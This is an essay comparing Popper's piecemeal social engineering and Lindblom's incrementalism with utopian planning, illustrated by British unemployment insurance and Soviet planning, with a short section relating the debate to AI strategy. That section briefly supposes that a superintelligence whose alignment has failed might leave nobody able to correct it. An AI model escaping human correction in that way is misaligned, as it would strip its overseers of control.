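# Piecemeal reform of concrete evils versus utopian blueprints, from Popper and Lindblom to AI strategy

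## Two ways to reform a society

Piecemeal social engineering is the philosopher Karl Popper's name for reforming particular institutions to remove particular evils, checking the results and making corrections along the way. Around 1940, with dictatorships in mind, he contrasted it with utopian engineering, which remakes a whole society according to a plan of its ideal state. In the 1950s, the American political scientist Charles Lindblom also came to favor small, revisable steps, but he started from the daily work of government offices. People who think about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) now have a similar argument about whether to repair the technology's harms as they appear or to decide first where it should lead.

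A government can handle unemployment in either way. In 1911 the British Parliament began narrowly, with compulsory insurance against job loss in a few trades. Whiteside (2015), in *Who Were the Unemployed*, counts five trades in the original scheme. According to EBSCO's *Great Britain Establishes Unemployment Benefits*, Parliament chose trades in which employment fluctuated most, such as construction and shipbuilding, and the law covered about two and a half million workers. Employers, workers and the state each paid a modest sum for every week of insured work. In 1916 the government added munitions workers, whom it expected to lose their jobs when peace came, and after the war it extended cover to most manual workers. Parliament rewrote the rules in 1920, in 1927 and again in the early 1930s, and from 1934 a standing committee monitored the scheme's finances. Throughout, the unemployed could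 draw benefits without ministers first having to decide what a good economy would look like.

A planner, by contrast, sees unemployment as a symptom of an economy that nobody has organised, and so wants to design the whole of it: what the country should produce, how many workers each industry needs, who trains them and where they live. If the plan works, everyone has a job and unemployment insurance is unnecessary.

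The Soviet Union made the best-known attempt at planning of this kind. Alexander (2024), in *The Open Society as an Enemy*, takes an example from a BBC documentary. Planners predicted the number of deaths in a year and told funeral directors how many coffins to make. If the plan called for 1,000 coffins and only 800 people died, workers still had to build the other 200. This was because each part of the plan depended on other parts, so stopping early meant finding another use for the wood and labour, and only someone on the spot could judge that. By the time the central planners had heard and recalculated, it would have been too late.

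Real cases are often harder to classify than this pair. When Popper wrote his political books, he counted the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal reform (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Popper*), probably in part because he still thought of the Russian revolution as a progressive event. In a 1940 lecture, *Ideal and Reality in Society* (reprinted in leontrolski 2022, *Karl Popper on rewrites*), he credited the piecemeal method with every real success so far in improving matters, "Russia included". He later condemned Soviet communism without reservation. Since Popper himself had this much trouble applying the distinction, it needs to be broken into its parts.

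### Target, step size and method

The insurance scheme and the economic plan differ in *target*, *step size* (how much of society changes at once) and *method*. The scheme targeted a concrete evil, meaning a harm that people suffer now and can describe, while the plan served an ideal. British governments tried a measure, looked at what it did and amended it, whereas Soviet planners worked out the answer beforehand and then carried it out.

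Popper himself gave different accounts of what made reform piecemeal, as Cornelissen (2014) traces in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*. At first the difference seems to be scale, as the word "piecemeal" suggests, with the reformer changing institutions little by little. But in *The Poverty of Historicism*, his book on the methods of social science, Popper admitted that he had "put no limits to the scope" of piecemeal reform. He now wrote that the utopian has decided in advance that society needs complete reconstruction, whereas the piecemeal engineer keeps an open mind about how far a reform will have to go. Elsewhere he distinguished the two by their ends, saying that the piecemeal reformer fights the most urgent evils while the utopian pursues an ultimate good.

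Cornelissen concludes that the distinction is hard to maintain, since Popper objected to large plans because the knowledge for them did not exist "at present", and knowledge can grow. Alexander points out a related slip. Popper says that we cannot have such knowledge, but the only reason he gives is that we lack practice. Both criticisms weaken the distinction if the two camps differ in step size, but much less if they differ in method. In the 1940 lecture, Popper allows that an engineer may plan an entire factory on paper, because engineers have already made their mistakes on smaller jobs. A government that had learned in the same way could take a bigger step without giving up trial and correction.

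Popper also separates the target of reform from its method there. In this debate, a blueprint is a fairly detailed description of the ideal society and of the path to it. Popper's piecemeal politician "may or may not have a blueprint of society before his mind", but he must put relieving the suffering of people now alive ahead of any blueprint.

Reformers choose both how large a step to take and whether to pursue an ideal or fight a concrete evil, and these choices can be combined in more than two ways. The Fabian socialists in Britain took small steps towards an ideal: they wanted a socialist economy and meant to reach it through a long series of ordinary Acts of Parliament. Popper supported a very large step against a concrete evil, war. He wanted institutions that would prevent armed aggression between states, modelled on those that prevent crime within them. He thought the task was not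 even very difficult, although others called it utopian.

A large step can be defended as a trial. Popper's imagined opponent calls the rebuilding of a whole society an experiment, arguing that socialism in a single village would teach nothing useful. Popper replied that we learn most by altering one institution at a time. A government can also take small steps by plan and execution, for example by fixing a thirty-year timetable of tiny changes to the pension age and then refusing to look at their effects.

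Step size is the hardest of these notions to define. Popper's examples of small experiments range from reserving a theatre ticket to introducing a new tax. He grants that a tax has repercussions throughout society, so he must be measuring a step by how much reformers redesign, however widespread the effects. Alexander objects that a choice between reforming single institutions and complete reconstruction leaves out everything in between. Some problems are so entangled that solving one affects the others, for better or worse. A reformer does better to address such problems together, which Alexander calls multifaceted social engineering. Unemployment is a fairly good example, since it is linked to wages, training and housing.

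The choices are related. It is easier to see what a small change did and to reverse it, so people who favour trial and correction usually favour small steps too. But an argument for correcting mistakes doesn't count against having an ideal, and showing that large steps are dangerous doesn't establish that reform should target evils.

### Popper and Lindblom

Popper (1902–1994) came to politics from the philosophy of science. Born in Vienna, he made his name with a 1934 book in which he argued that a hypothesis is scientific only if observation could show it to be false. He was of Jewish origin and decided to leave Austria as Nazism advanced, taking up a lectureship in Christchurch, New Zealand, early in 1937 (Munz 1998, *Popper, Karl Raimund*). There he wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, published in London in 1945. He described it and *The Poverty of Historicism* as his "war effort".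 He was attacking totalitarianism and the doctrine behind it, which he called historicism. This is the belief that history obeys laws from which one can predict where humanity is going. He traced it from Plato through Hegel to Marx.

"Social engineering" was a term of approval in this debate. Engineers ask whether an institution serves the purposes people have chosen, and redesign it if it does not, whereas historicists ask what part it plays in the course of history. Cornelissen stresses that this was the primary division for Popper, and that the dispute between piecemeal and utopian reformers is one among engineers. The utopian engineer's mistake is to take his ends from a supposed destiny and use engineering to reach it. Munz adds that Popper became known in Christchurch as an opponent of communism, at a time when many people saw the alliance with the Soviet Union as a battle for socialism.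 That reputation is somewhat at odds with his generous view of the early Soviet reforms.

Lindblom (1917–2018) grew up in Turlock, a small Californian town where his parents ran a grocery until it went bankrupt in the Depression, and he trained as an economist. According to the American Political Science Association's obituary, *In Memoriam* (2018), some colleagues at the University of Minnesota thought him dangerously radical, and the university eventually fired him. At Yale, he soon heard that he had little chance of a permanent post in economics. He found an ally in the political scientist Robert Dahl, and their 1953 book compared markets, hierarchies, bargaining and elected government as ways of coordinating a society. Yale then gave Lindblom a tenured joint position in economics and political science, and he stayed until 1987.

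Lindblom (1959) argued against a picture of rational administration as synoptic analysis, the attempt to weigh all goals, options and consequences before deciding. *The science of "muddling" through* opens with an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. The administrator might list every relevant value in order of importance (full employment, reasonable business profit, the protection of small savings, no stock market crash) and then rate all possible outcomes by how well they serve those values. Lindblom thought officials know too little to do this, and he preferred a series of small corrections that lead away from present ills.

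The administrator in this example has an ordinary aim, keeping people in work, and no vision of an ideal state. Lindblom criticizes only the administrator's method, whereas Popper criticizes the utopian's goal as well, so the two men agree on less than one might assume. Lindblom also did not equate small steps with timid politics, though his critics often took incrementalism for conservatism. As *In Memoriam* observes, advocating small steps implies nothing about their pace or direction.

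### Why AI strategy has taken up the dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people want.

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill writes that many of the biggest companies are racing to build superintelligence, and he expects it to bring more change than the printing press, the steam engine or electricity did. Anyone planning for a change that large has to decide whether fixing harms as they appear is enough.

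The case for a piecemeal approach to AI resembles the case for the insurance scheme. Developers can release a system, watch what people do with it, fix what goes wrong and try again, and nobody knows enough about a world with superintelligence to design it. The case against is that the insurance scheme could be corrected because its faults emerged over years and Parliament kept the power to change the law. A technology that transforms many things at once may not allow years for correction, and a superintelligence whose alignment has failed might leave nobody able to correct it.

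MacAskill equates Popper's piecemeal engineering with solving the most urgent near-term problems one by one, and thinks it gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together and somebody has to rank them. Popper did have a ranking rule, to attack the greatest evil first, but it gives no clear answer when faster AI would cure diseases sooner and slower AI would leave more time for security, because there is an evil on both sides. Target, step size and method are separate here too, since a company that ships modest upgrades and patches them in response to complaints may still be determined to build AGI.

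The disagreement is about four points, and unemployment insurance illustrates each. The first is that piecemeal reform may get stuck. A scheme can improve with every amendment until no single small change would improve it further, even though a quite different way of supporting people out of work would be better still. The second is that piecemeal reform may lead to outcomes nobody chose. Between 1916 and 1923, successive amendments gradually weakened the principle that a worker's contributions earn the benefit. Each met a need of the moment, but perhaps nobody had decided on their combined effect.

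Parliament can see a shortfall in an insurance fund from the accounts and raise the contribution, but people notice other errors late or cannot undo them. Popper also expected people to agree on existing suffering more easily than on an ideal, since those who suffer can judge for themselves. Yet Britons who agreed that unemployment was an evil still quarrelled about who deserved the benefit, and many movements that won reforms campaigned in the name of an ideal.

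## Popper's case for fighting concrete evils

In *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 lecture that he published the following year, Popper sets out the case for a view he calls utopianism before attacking it, and admits that he finds the view "all too attractive". The argument is that people act rationally when they make good use of the available means to some end, so anyone who wants to improve a state rationally must first decide what kind of state would be best, and only then look for the steps that lead there. Popper accepts that people need aims to act rationally, but the aim need not be a final state of society. City officials can try to end a cholera epidemic without having any opinion about the ideal constitution.

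Popper's main charge is that utopianism leads to violence, even when the utopians are kind and their ideal is good. He makes it in the lecture and in chapter 9 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. There and in *The Poverty of Historicism*, he also argues that people who rebuild everything at once can't learn from what they do.

### From blueprint to violence

Popper begins with the limits of science. Someone can use physics to work out how to build a plough or an atomic bomb, but not to decide which of the two to build. A social scientist designing an ideal society likewise has to get the ideal from somewhere other than science. Popper still thinks argument about ends often helps, and he offers his own lecture as an example. His case requires only that argument will sometimes fail to bring two sides together.

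Disagreement about the ideal society is a bigger problem for utopians than for other politicians. Two ordinary parties that disagree about it can still build a hospital together, but two groups of utopians can't start, because by their own theory no action is rational until they have agreed on the ideal. Their ideals may also be incompatible. *Popper's Critique of Utopianism and Defence of Negative Utilitarianism*, a blog essay that reconstructs the lecture step by step, gives the example of communists and anarcho-capitalists. Popper compares such quarrels to religious ones and expects each side to convert or crush its rivals.

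Building the ideal also takes a very long time. In *We can work it out*, Alexander (2024) gives the example of London's Elizabeth Line. Planners first suggested the ideas behind it in 1919, Parliament approved it in 2008, and it opened in 2022. Rebuilding a society would take generations. The builders will knock down people's houses and close their mills, so the government needs enough power to overrule anyone who complains. It must then pass that power to successors, who may not support the plan.

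People's ideas about what is desirable are likely to change over so long a period, especially because the rebuilding unsettles their lives. The steps already taken under the blueprint may then lead away from the new goal, and if the goal changes again the builders will go in circles. Popper says they may get "exactly nowhere" after all their sacrifices.

The planners can prevent this only by holding the aim constant, which means controlling what people think about it. Popper expects the planners to stamp out rival ideals and, as far as they can, even the memory of them, so that nobody revives those ideals in the decades ahead.

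Popper counts propaganda and the suppression of criticism as violence. The blog essay objects that a regime might shape minds so thoroughly that everyone sincerely agreed with it, and that "violence" seems the wrong word for destroying freedom of thought in this way. The objection to the word is fair, but it does little to weaken the argument, because the last step requires only that people stop criticising, however the planners bring that about.

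People who suffer under a policy know a good deal about its faults, so a government that silences them loses feedback it needs, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its account of Popper. Its planners keep making mistakes but hear about fewer of them. Knowt's *Popper 1944*, a set of study notes on *The Poverty of Historicism*, records Popper's suggestion that political power and social knowledge may be complementary, in the sense that planners who gain more of one end up with less of the other. Even a benevolent planner may be unable to find out whether the results match the plan.

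This argument establishes a tendency at most. It is weakest where it depends on planners keeping their aim fixed, since many people with an ideal are willing to revise it. The blog essay describes such utopians, who think of progress as a moving frontier and expect to set a new goal whenever they reach the last one. Popper's argument hardly applies to them, because it is about detailed ideals that supporters refuse to change and mean to impose on everyone.

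Piecemeal reformers, too, change their minds about what matters. According to the essay, bullying and sexual harassment are now prominent public concerns, though few people would once have listed them among society's great problems. But a government that turns its attention from disease to harassment still has its hospitals, whereas a utopian plan abandoned halfway may be worth very little.

### What planners can learn

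Suppose a government rebuilds its schools, courts, farms and housing in the same five years, and afterwards people are healthier but more of them are in prison. Nobody can tell which change caused which result. Popper thought this normally happened when everything was changed at once, and that it made such changes useless as experiments. Econlib's *fine tuning policy* quotes his description of the alternative. The piecemeal engineer expects every reform to have some unwanted consequences, and rejects any reform so complex that he could no longer "disentangle causes and effects".

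The utopian engineer also faces surprises, and more of them, because a larger change has more unforeseen repercussions. His plan doesn't cover them, so he has to improvise, which Popper called "unplanned planning". In practice, both kinds of engineer make small adjustments. The piecemeal engineer makes them on purpose and watches the results, but the utopian makes them in a hurry, without preparation, while the rest of society is also changing.

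Many of the surprises come from people, who will use even a carefully designed institution in ways the designer didn't intend. A planner committed to the design will be tempted to change the people. Popper writes that such planners begin by promising a new society fit for men and women to live in, and end by trying to "mould" men and women to fit it. This ruins the experiment, because no result could ever count as a failure. If citizens are miserable, the planner can always reply that they have not yet adapted.

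The Econlib essay questions whether piecemeal reformers do much better. Car designers can refine the same model for fifty years because their feedback is quick and accurate and next year's problems resemble this year's. Reformers of a national health system seldom have either advantage. The essay cites the economists Amy Finkelstein and Liran Einav, who describe American health care as a series of repairs, each creating the problem that the next had to solve. This shows that taking small steps doesn't guarantee learning from them. It doesn't make a complete redesign more attractive, though, because the effects of a redesign would be even harder to trace.

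Popper also made the stronger claim, which Alexander disputes, that utopian planners "cannot possess" the knowledge they need. Their lack of practice doesn't establish that. Someone who has never tried to learn Finnish can't speak it, but that doesn't mean he would fail if he tried. Planners who gained experience might likewise acquire the knowledge they need.

If so, Popper has shown that utopian engineering would succeed only if several conditions held together, not that it is impossible. The society would need leaders benevolent and skilful enough to persuade people to make sacrifices, successors who stayed committed to the same plan, and enough knowledge of what people want now and will want later. Alexander thinks that every society has to worry about its leaders and their successors, so the argument depends mostly on the condition about knowledge. He perhaps dismisses the problem of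 succession too quickly. Dropping a half-finished plan for everything does more harm than dropping a previous government's railway plans in a democracy, because it leaves the country with no working arrangement to fall back on.

Alexander nevertheless thinks Popper was right about the knowledge, for a reason Popper didn't give. People repeatedly tried to get the experience and failed. His main example is the Soviet Union. Besides the surplus coffins, he describes furniture factories whose managers met their targets by using up raw materials, and so made ever bigger sofas and ever heavier chandeliers. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev complained that the chandeliers might pull down the ceilings. His remedy was to attach prices to things, but central planners were to set them.

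These cases support Popper to different degrees. The coffins show a lack of knowledge, but the chandeliers mainly show bad incentives, because the workers knew nobody wanted them so heavy. Alexander also blames part of the Soviet failure on the leaders' paranoia, and it is hard to say how large that part was. The Soviet Union changed its property laws, political system and methods of production together, so it is itself an experiment whose results are hard to interpret. Repeated failures by planners make it more likely that the knowledge is out of reach, but they don't prove it.

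### The rule and its supports

Popper argues that governments should work to remove concrete evils and leave abstract goods alone. He says they should fight poverty by ensuring that everybody has a minimum income, epidemics by building hospitals and medical schools, and illiteracy in the way they fight crime. In each case he insists on "direct means". A reformer who hopes to end poverty by first creating a society in which it couldn't arise is using indirect means, and the poor get no help until that society exists. Popper's reformer picks the evil that seems most urgent and patiently tries to persuade others that they can get rid of it.

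He supports the rule partly by appeal to experience. Many people know poverty, unemployment and disease at first hand, and the rest of us meet people who can describe them. We can listen to their claims, assess them as a fair judge would, and look for remedies that don't create worse evils. He says we know ideals only from our own dreams and those of poets and prophets. The contrast is real but limited, because people who have lived through unemployment know how bad it is without necessarily knowing what causes it or what would cure it.

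Popper's case also depends, more than he seems to notice, on the agreement he expects about evils. He began by arguing that science can't settle ultimate ends, but it can't establish that we should reduce suffering either. Cornelissen argues that if reason can't choose between ultimate goods, Popper needs to explain how it can choose between fighting misery and pursuing a good, and his theory of science doesn't explain this. Popper admits that even his own commitment to settling disputes by argument rests on an "irrational faith", since one can't argue somebody into listening to arguments.

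His preference for fighting evils over pursuing ideals therefore depends heavily on whether people agree about evils, and the blog essay doubts that they agree nearly as much as he supposed. The essay also questions whether evils and ideals are so different. Calling something an evil implies that a good society would be without it, and a long enough list of such absences starts to look like a utopia. The essay then offers a reply on Popper's behalf. The opposite of great pain is great pleasure, but someone who treats pain is aiming at a state in between, where the pain has stopped and the patient can decide what to do next.

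Popper's remaining argument is moral. He holds that all generations have an equal right to consideration, so nobody may treat the misery of one as a means to the happiness of later ones, however happy or numerous those would be. The utopian reasoning that justifies sacrificing this generation for the next would also justify sacrificing the next for the one after it, and so on. He adds that humanity's future ends in extinction.

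This argument rules out trading misery now for happiness later. It gives much less guidance on accepting some misery now to prevent greater misery later, as when a government taxes people heavily to avert a war. Popper cared about such cases, and in the same lecture he warns that the new weapons might destroy civilisation, perhaps within ten years of the Second World War. Nobody in 1947 had lived through a nuclear war between states. If preventing one is a legitimate aim, as he plainly thought, governments may sometimes act against evils that no one can yet describe from experience.

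### Negative utilitarianism

Popper's view of misery and happiness is a form of negative utilitarianism, which gives reducing suffering priority over increasing happiness. Classical utilitarians put pleasure and pain on a single scale and try to maximize the total. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Popper rejected this scale. He denied that pain is just negative pleasure, and especially that one person's pleasure could make up for another's pain. He wrote that someone who is suffering makes "a direct moral appeal" for help, and that someone who is already doing well has no similar claim to be made happier.

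Popper saw a parallel with science, where researchers make progress by eliminating false theories and never reach a final truth. A government might likewise do better by fighting concrete evils, which are a clearer target than happiness. He also thought that aiming at happiness was dangerous, because officials who try to make people happy tend to impose their own idea of what happiness requires.

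Popper didn't despise happiness. Cornelissen quotes an unpublished paper from the mid-1940s in which he says that few things matter more in our lives than our hopes, dreams, and aesthetic and religious ideals. He thought these belonged to private life and that forcing them on the public spoils them.

The name "negative utilitarianism" seems to come from the philosopher R. N. Smart's short reply to Popper, published in *Mind* in 1958. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. Using it would prevent all future suffering, whereas everyone now living, and their descendants, would otherwise endure at least some. A ruler whose only duty was to minimise suffering would therefore have to use it. Since that would be monstrous, minimising suffering can't be the whole of morality.

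One reply on Popper's behalf is that he never made reducing suffering the only principle of public policy. In a note to *The Open Society* he offers "minimize suffering" as one fundamental principle and grants that there are others. He wanted everyone to have the right to arrange his own life, so far as this is compatible with the equal rights of others, and he agreed with Kant that no person may be used as a mere means. A ruler who kills everybody to end suffering, without asking them, violates both principles. The reply succeeds, but it depends on the principles about rights, and the political theorist Jeremy Shearmur, whom Cornelissen cites, sees a tension between them and the rule about suffering. Popper doesn't explain which should give way when they conflict.

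Another reply is that happiness also counts, but less than suffering. How much this helps depends on the weighting. If the smallest reduction in suffering outranks any amount of happiness, the ruler must still fire, because he can reduce suffering to nothing. If suffering merely counts for more than happiness, he must fire only when there is enough suffering in the world, which is less absurd but still troubling.

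Simon Knutsson's *The World Destruction Argument* (2019) applies Smart's objection to classical utilitarianism as well. A classical utilitarian ruler who could painlessly kill everyone and replace them with happier beings would apparently have to do so. If that is right, Smart's objection counts against any theory that judges acts only by the sum of their results, and gives no special reason to prefer the classical version.

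The most useful reply for politics may come from Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, a classical utilitarian. He rejected negative utilitarianism as an ultimate principle but recommended it as a rule of thumb, because removing people's miseries is usually the most we can do for them. Popper's reformer needs only the rule of thumb. A finance minister can put a hospital before an opera house without taking a position on painless extinction.

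### Where piecemeal reform ends

Popper's rule allows ambitious reform. He says he doesn't criticise political ideals as such, and he points out that people have realised many ideals once declared impossible. His example is civil peace, since most people in a well-run state now live under institutions that suppress crime without tyranny. He allows reformers blueprints for single institutions, such as health insurance, arbitration courts or a budget designed to prevent depressions. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he also allows constitutional reform, and even a series of reforms that eventually changes the class structure of society.

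Popper allows so much that it is hard to say what he forbids. His early view that the Soviet experiments were piecemeal is a good test. If the size of a change determines whether it is piecemeal, he was wrong, since the Bolsheviks took over most of industry within a few years. The answer is unclear if the target is what matters, because they campaigned against illiteracy, one of Popper's own examples, but also meant to build communism.

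Their method is harder still to classify, because Popper's own theory predicts that utopian planners will improvise when their plans go wrong. A change of course therefore doesn't show by itself which kind of reformer is at work. In 1921, for example, after famine and peasant revolts, Lenin stopped seizing grain and let people trade privately again. A sympathetic observer in the 1940s might understandably have called this piecemeal, because the government seemed to have tried something, seen it fail and corrected it.

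Collectivisation, which began at the end of the 1920s, is easier to judge. When the government forced peasants onto collective farms, output fell sharply and many peasants resisted. The leaders improvised here as well, but while Lenin had responded to bad results in 1921 by changing the policy, Stalin kept to the plan and killed the people who stood in its way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the deaths from starvation and killing at some ten million.

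This fits the distinction Popper drew in *The Poverty of Historicism* between reformers with an open mind and those who have decided in advance. But outsiders can't see whether a reformer has an open mind. One party might introduce a minimum income to relieve poverty and another might do so as the first stage in abolishing wage labour, but the law would initially be the same. Cornelissen worries that we could judge whether a programme had been acceptable only by whether it succeeded, and by then it is too late to choose.

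Popper's account of democracy suggests a test that is easier to apply. He defined democracies as governments that people can get rid of "without bloodshed", for example through elections. People who can do this can stop a reform that is hurting them, whatever its planners intended. By this standard the Soviet government had already failed in 1921. It had suppressed the rival parties and left the peasants no way to object except revolt, and Lenin changed course only after they revolted.

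However, this is a test of the government, and it doesn't follow from the idea of piecemeal engineering alone. Popper warned that too much planning would give the state too much power and destroy freedom, but then described the danger as one more problem for piecemeal engineers to solve. Cornelissen replies that this assumes the engineers will be democrats. Popper elsewhere accepts that they need not be, saying that people can use piecemeal methods for totalitarian purposes as well as liberal ones. For example, a dictator who wants quieter prisons can change one rule at a time, compare the results with what he expected and correct his mistakes.

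## Lindblom's case for policy that moves away from ills

Popper saw reform as a way for a society to learn from its mistakes. Lindblom favored small steps because officials have to choose policies for problems they only partly understand, on behalf of people who want different things.

### Root and branch

Lindblom's 1959 article on muddling through compares two ways of making policy on inflation. The "root" method is synoptic analysis. The official ranks his values and works out how much of one he would trade for another. He then lists every possible policy, from abolishing prices and markets to removing all public controls. He uses economic theory to predict what each policy would do, and picks the one that achieves the most of what he values. Lindblom chose the name "root" because the official goes back to fundamentals every time.

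The "branch" method starts from what the government is already doing. The official makes stable prices his main aim, perhaps compromising somewhat for full employment, and disregards most other values. He considers the few policies that occur to him, most of them familiar from old controversies. No theory can predict their effects precisely, so he relies on what happened when governments took similar steps before. He chooses one, expecting it to work only partly and to face the problem again.

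The root and branch methods also have different tests of a good policy, which the University of Utah's *Muddling Through* compares in a table. Under the root method, a good policy is the best means to an agreed end. Under the branch method, it is usually enough that analysts agree on the policy, even if they have different ends in mind.

Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, told economists who wanted Congress to budget more systematically that he thought the root method was out of reach. The federal budget document alone ran to 2,000 pages, and nobody could make the thousands of comparisons a real overview required. Dividing the work among committees helps, but someone still has to fit the parts together, and each committee develops its own goals. He quoted Charles Hitch of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, who had found that a simple model could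 capture most of what matters about traffic on the George Washington Bridge but almost nothing of what matters in a major foreign-policy decision. So Lindblom objected to using the root method on complicated problems, where he suspected that trying harder to be comprehensive might even make decisions worse.

However, *Assessing incrementalism*, a review of the theory some fifty years on, points out that limited knowledge doesn't always make officials cautious. An official who wants to look decisive, thinks the whole banking system is failing and faces few checks may well take a large gamble. Lindblom's case therefore also needs the claim that the results of small steps are easier to predict and repair than those of large ones.

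### Choosing values and policies together

Lindblom thought that an official facing a complex choice can't settle his values first and investigate the facts afterwards, though an economist might say he can. He compared the official to someone buying a car. The buyer compares particular cars, rather than first deciding how much speed, convenience, status and pleasure in owning something new he wants. Some values occur to him only while he is comparing, and he may not have thought about beauty until he began to consider buying a car. If someone asked him afterwards what his preferences were, he could do little more than point to the car he bought and the ones he rejected.

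In the same way, few people can say how much inflation they would accept for a given fall in unemployment until they compare policies that offer different amounts of both. A ranking that put employment above stable prices wouldn't help them much. Most people would probably accept slightly higher prices to create jobs if unemployment were 12 per cent and inflation 2 per cent, but they might well refuse if unemployment were 3 per cent and inflation 20 per cent. They need to know how much a little more of one thing is worth in the present situation, and they can find out which trades are available only by comparing policies.

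Officials can't get the ranking from voters either. A candidate's victory doesn't show that his supporters share all his positions, and most budget questions never come up in a campaign. People even disagree about which things are ends. One voter wants lower taxes for their own sake, while another wants them as a means to full employment. A government that insisted on settling this first might never cut taxes, although both voters would support the cut. Committee members can likewise agree on a sales tax for incompatible reasons.

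This argument is more persuasive about exact trade-offs than about values in general. Someone who has never compared two policies on inflation can still rule out shooting shopkeepers who raise their prices. The argument also makes it hard to see how an official could choose wrongly, since he defines his objectives by choosing. Lindblom answers in a footnote that the rationality of a decision depends mainly on how accurately the official predicted its results. But then an official who predicted everything correctly would have made no mistake, even if the country came to regret his policy. Lindblom partly guards against this by expecting people to learn what they value from living with their policies, but they can learn this only after the policies have had their effects.

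### Disjointed incrementalism

In *A Strategy of Decision* (1963), Lindblom and the philosopher David Braybrooke expanded the branch method into eight habits that support one another, and called the set disjointed incrementalism. According to *Assessing incrementalism*, at least four of their reasons for it concerned the limits of thought. People have limited intellects and limited knowledge, can't construct a consistent measure of social welfare, and can't consider facts and values separately.

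Most of the habits make a problem smaller. Analysts consider only a few options, only how these differ from present policy, and only some of the consequences. They adjust their objectives to what the available policies can achieve, and they redefine the problem as information comes in. An official reviewing unemployment insurance, for example, might ask only what four more weeks of benefit would cost and whom they would help. If there isn't enough money, he may settle for helping families with children. If he then finds that most claimants used to work in one dying industry, he may redefine the problem as one of retraining.

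The method is "disjointed" because many people in different places analyse parts of a problem without anyone putting the parts together. Lindblom relies on this to defend leaving out important consequences, which would otherwise sound reckless. He imagines a President who plans new highways for defence, lighter traffic and economic development, without considering road deaths, demolished homes or the profits of toll roads. The toll-road authorities object when the plan reaches Congress. Years later, churchmen notice that people are out driving on Sundays and look for ways to bring them back to church, perhaps without ever connecting the problem with the highways. The method protects only values whose defenders have some power. Delay is another difficulty, since a defender who turns up years later can't do much about demolished homes.

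Braybrooke and Lindblom also wanted officials to look more for ills to escape than for goals to reach. They called this a remedial orientation. People can often recognise an ill without being able to say what they want instead. City officials may know that emergency rooms are turning patients away even if they have not agreed on what an excellent health service would be. This habit fits with the others because an ill is part of the present situation and usually suggests policies fairly close to the present one. Officials can also change their aims as one ill recedes and another becomes more noticeable.

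The contrast between removing ills and pursuing positive goals is sometimes only verbal, since "reduce unemployment" and "raise employment" can describe the same policy. It matters when nobody can specify the positive goal. Even then, a remedial orientation narrows the choice of policy but doesn't settle it. A government can reduce inflation by raising interest rates, raising taxes or freezing prices, and each of these creates different ills for different people, which officials still have to compare.

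Policy can also try to avoid an ill that does not exist yet. *The Ambitions of Policy Design* (Dryzek and Ripley, 1988) discusses the political scientist Harold Lasswell's proposal for a "politics of prevention", in which analysts describe a likely but unwanted future, such as a militarised "garrison state", in the hope that people will act to avoid it. This approach still moves away from an ill, but it loses much of what makes the branch method work, because nobody has lived with the ill and there may be no earlier small steps to learn from.

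Serial analysis, or serial policy-making, means returning to the same problem repeatedly, with each step correcting the last. The British Parliament did this with unemployment insurance, rewriting the rules many times after 1911. Officials who expect to return can leave things out, because an omission that matters will often show up as a problem they can address later. They also get information they couldn't have had beforehand. Suppose a government suspects that higher benefits discourage people from looking for work, but doesn't know by how much. A small rise gives it a rough estimate without spending much. Officials then need less theory to predict the effects of the next step, because it resembles the last one.

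All this requires that each step leave later choices open. *Assessing incrementalism* treats this as one of the theory's weaker assumptions, because research on path dependence has shown that early choices can make later alternatives hard to adopt. In Dryzek and Ripley's example, a short stretch of motorway can congest the roads leading to it, and the government may then have to build a whole network to relieve them. To judge whether a step is really small, officials therefore need some theory of what it will lead to, but the reason for taking small steps was that their theories were weak.

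### Two reasons for the same advice

Dryzek and Ripley treat Popper's piecemeal engineering as "a thinking person's incrementalism". The two doctrines overlap because Popper and Lindblom both believed that nobody knew enough to redesign a society, and both wanted governments to start from present evils and expect surprises. Neither set a fixed limit on the size of a step. In 1953, Lindblom and Dahl defined incrementalism broadly enough to include larger changes, provided that people understood the consequences about as well as they understood the existing situation. Popper made a similar point when he said that experienced engineers can plan a whole factory on paper.

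Popper and Lindblom differ over the purpose of each policy step. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Popper's open society as one whose people would share the critical spirit of natural science. In Dryzek and Ripley's account, a Popperian policy should both relieve a problem and test the theory behind it. If the theory survives, the government extends the policy, and if not, it tries another direction. Lindblom's official mainly wants to reduce the problem and may never find out why it shrank.

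Suppose a Popperian official and a follower of Lindblom both want to raise unemployment benefits. The Popperian might raise them in only some towns, publish his prediction beforehand and invite anyone to criticise the result. The follower of Lindblom would probably raise them a little everywhere, listen to the complaints and adjust. The Popperian learns more if the experiment works. But Dryzek and Ripley doubt that reformers with weak theories can know which influences to control, or how long to wait before calling an experiment a failure.

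Conflicting values matter more to Lindblom than to Popper. Lindblom finds ills convenient to work on, and he thinks people who disagree about them can still agree on a policy. His argument doesn't depend on people agreeing about the worst evils or on suffering having a special moral claim, so it is harder to refute than Popper's. But it gives an official no particular reason to help those who suffer most.

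### The 1979 restatement

In *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), Lindblom answered the charge that incrementalism is timid by separating incremental politics, in which policy changes by small steps, from incremental analysis, which simplifies the study of a problem by methods such as comparing only options close to present policy. Either can happen without the other. A government can make a drastic change after hardly any analysis, and a parliament can receive a sweeping plan and pass one clause of it.

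Atkinson (2011), in *Lindblom's lament*, reports that Lindblom himself deplored incremental politics in the United States, where many officials, as well as corporations, can block a measure. Atkinson also describes later work by the political scientist George Tsebelis that fits the separation between incremental politics and incremental analysis. Tsebelis argues that only small changes get through when many players can veto a law and they disagree strongly with one another. This would be true no matter how analysts had studied the problem.

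Lindblom also denied that small steps are slow, arguing that the speed of change is the size of each step multiplied by its frequency. If a government raises hospital spending by 5 per cent a year for ten years, spending grows by about 63 per cent, because each rise builds on the last. That is more than twice the increase from a single 30 per cent reform, which the smaller rises overtake in the sixth year. Lindblom thought that small steps can also come more often, because they provoke less opposition.

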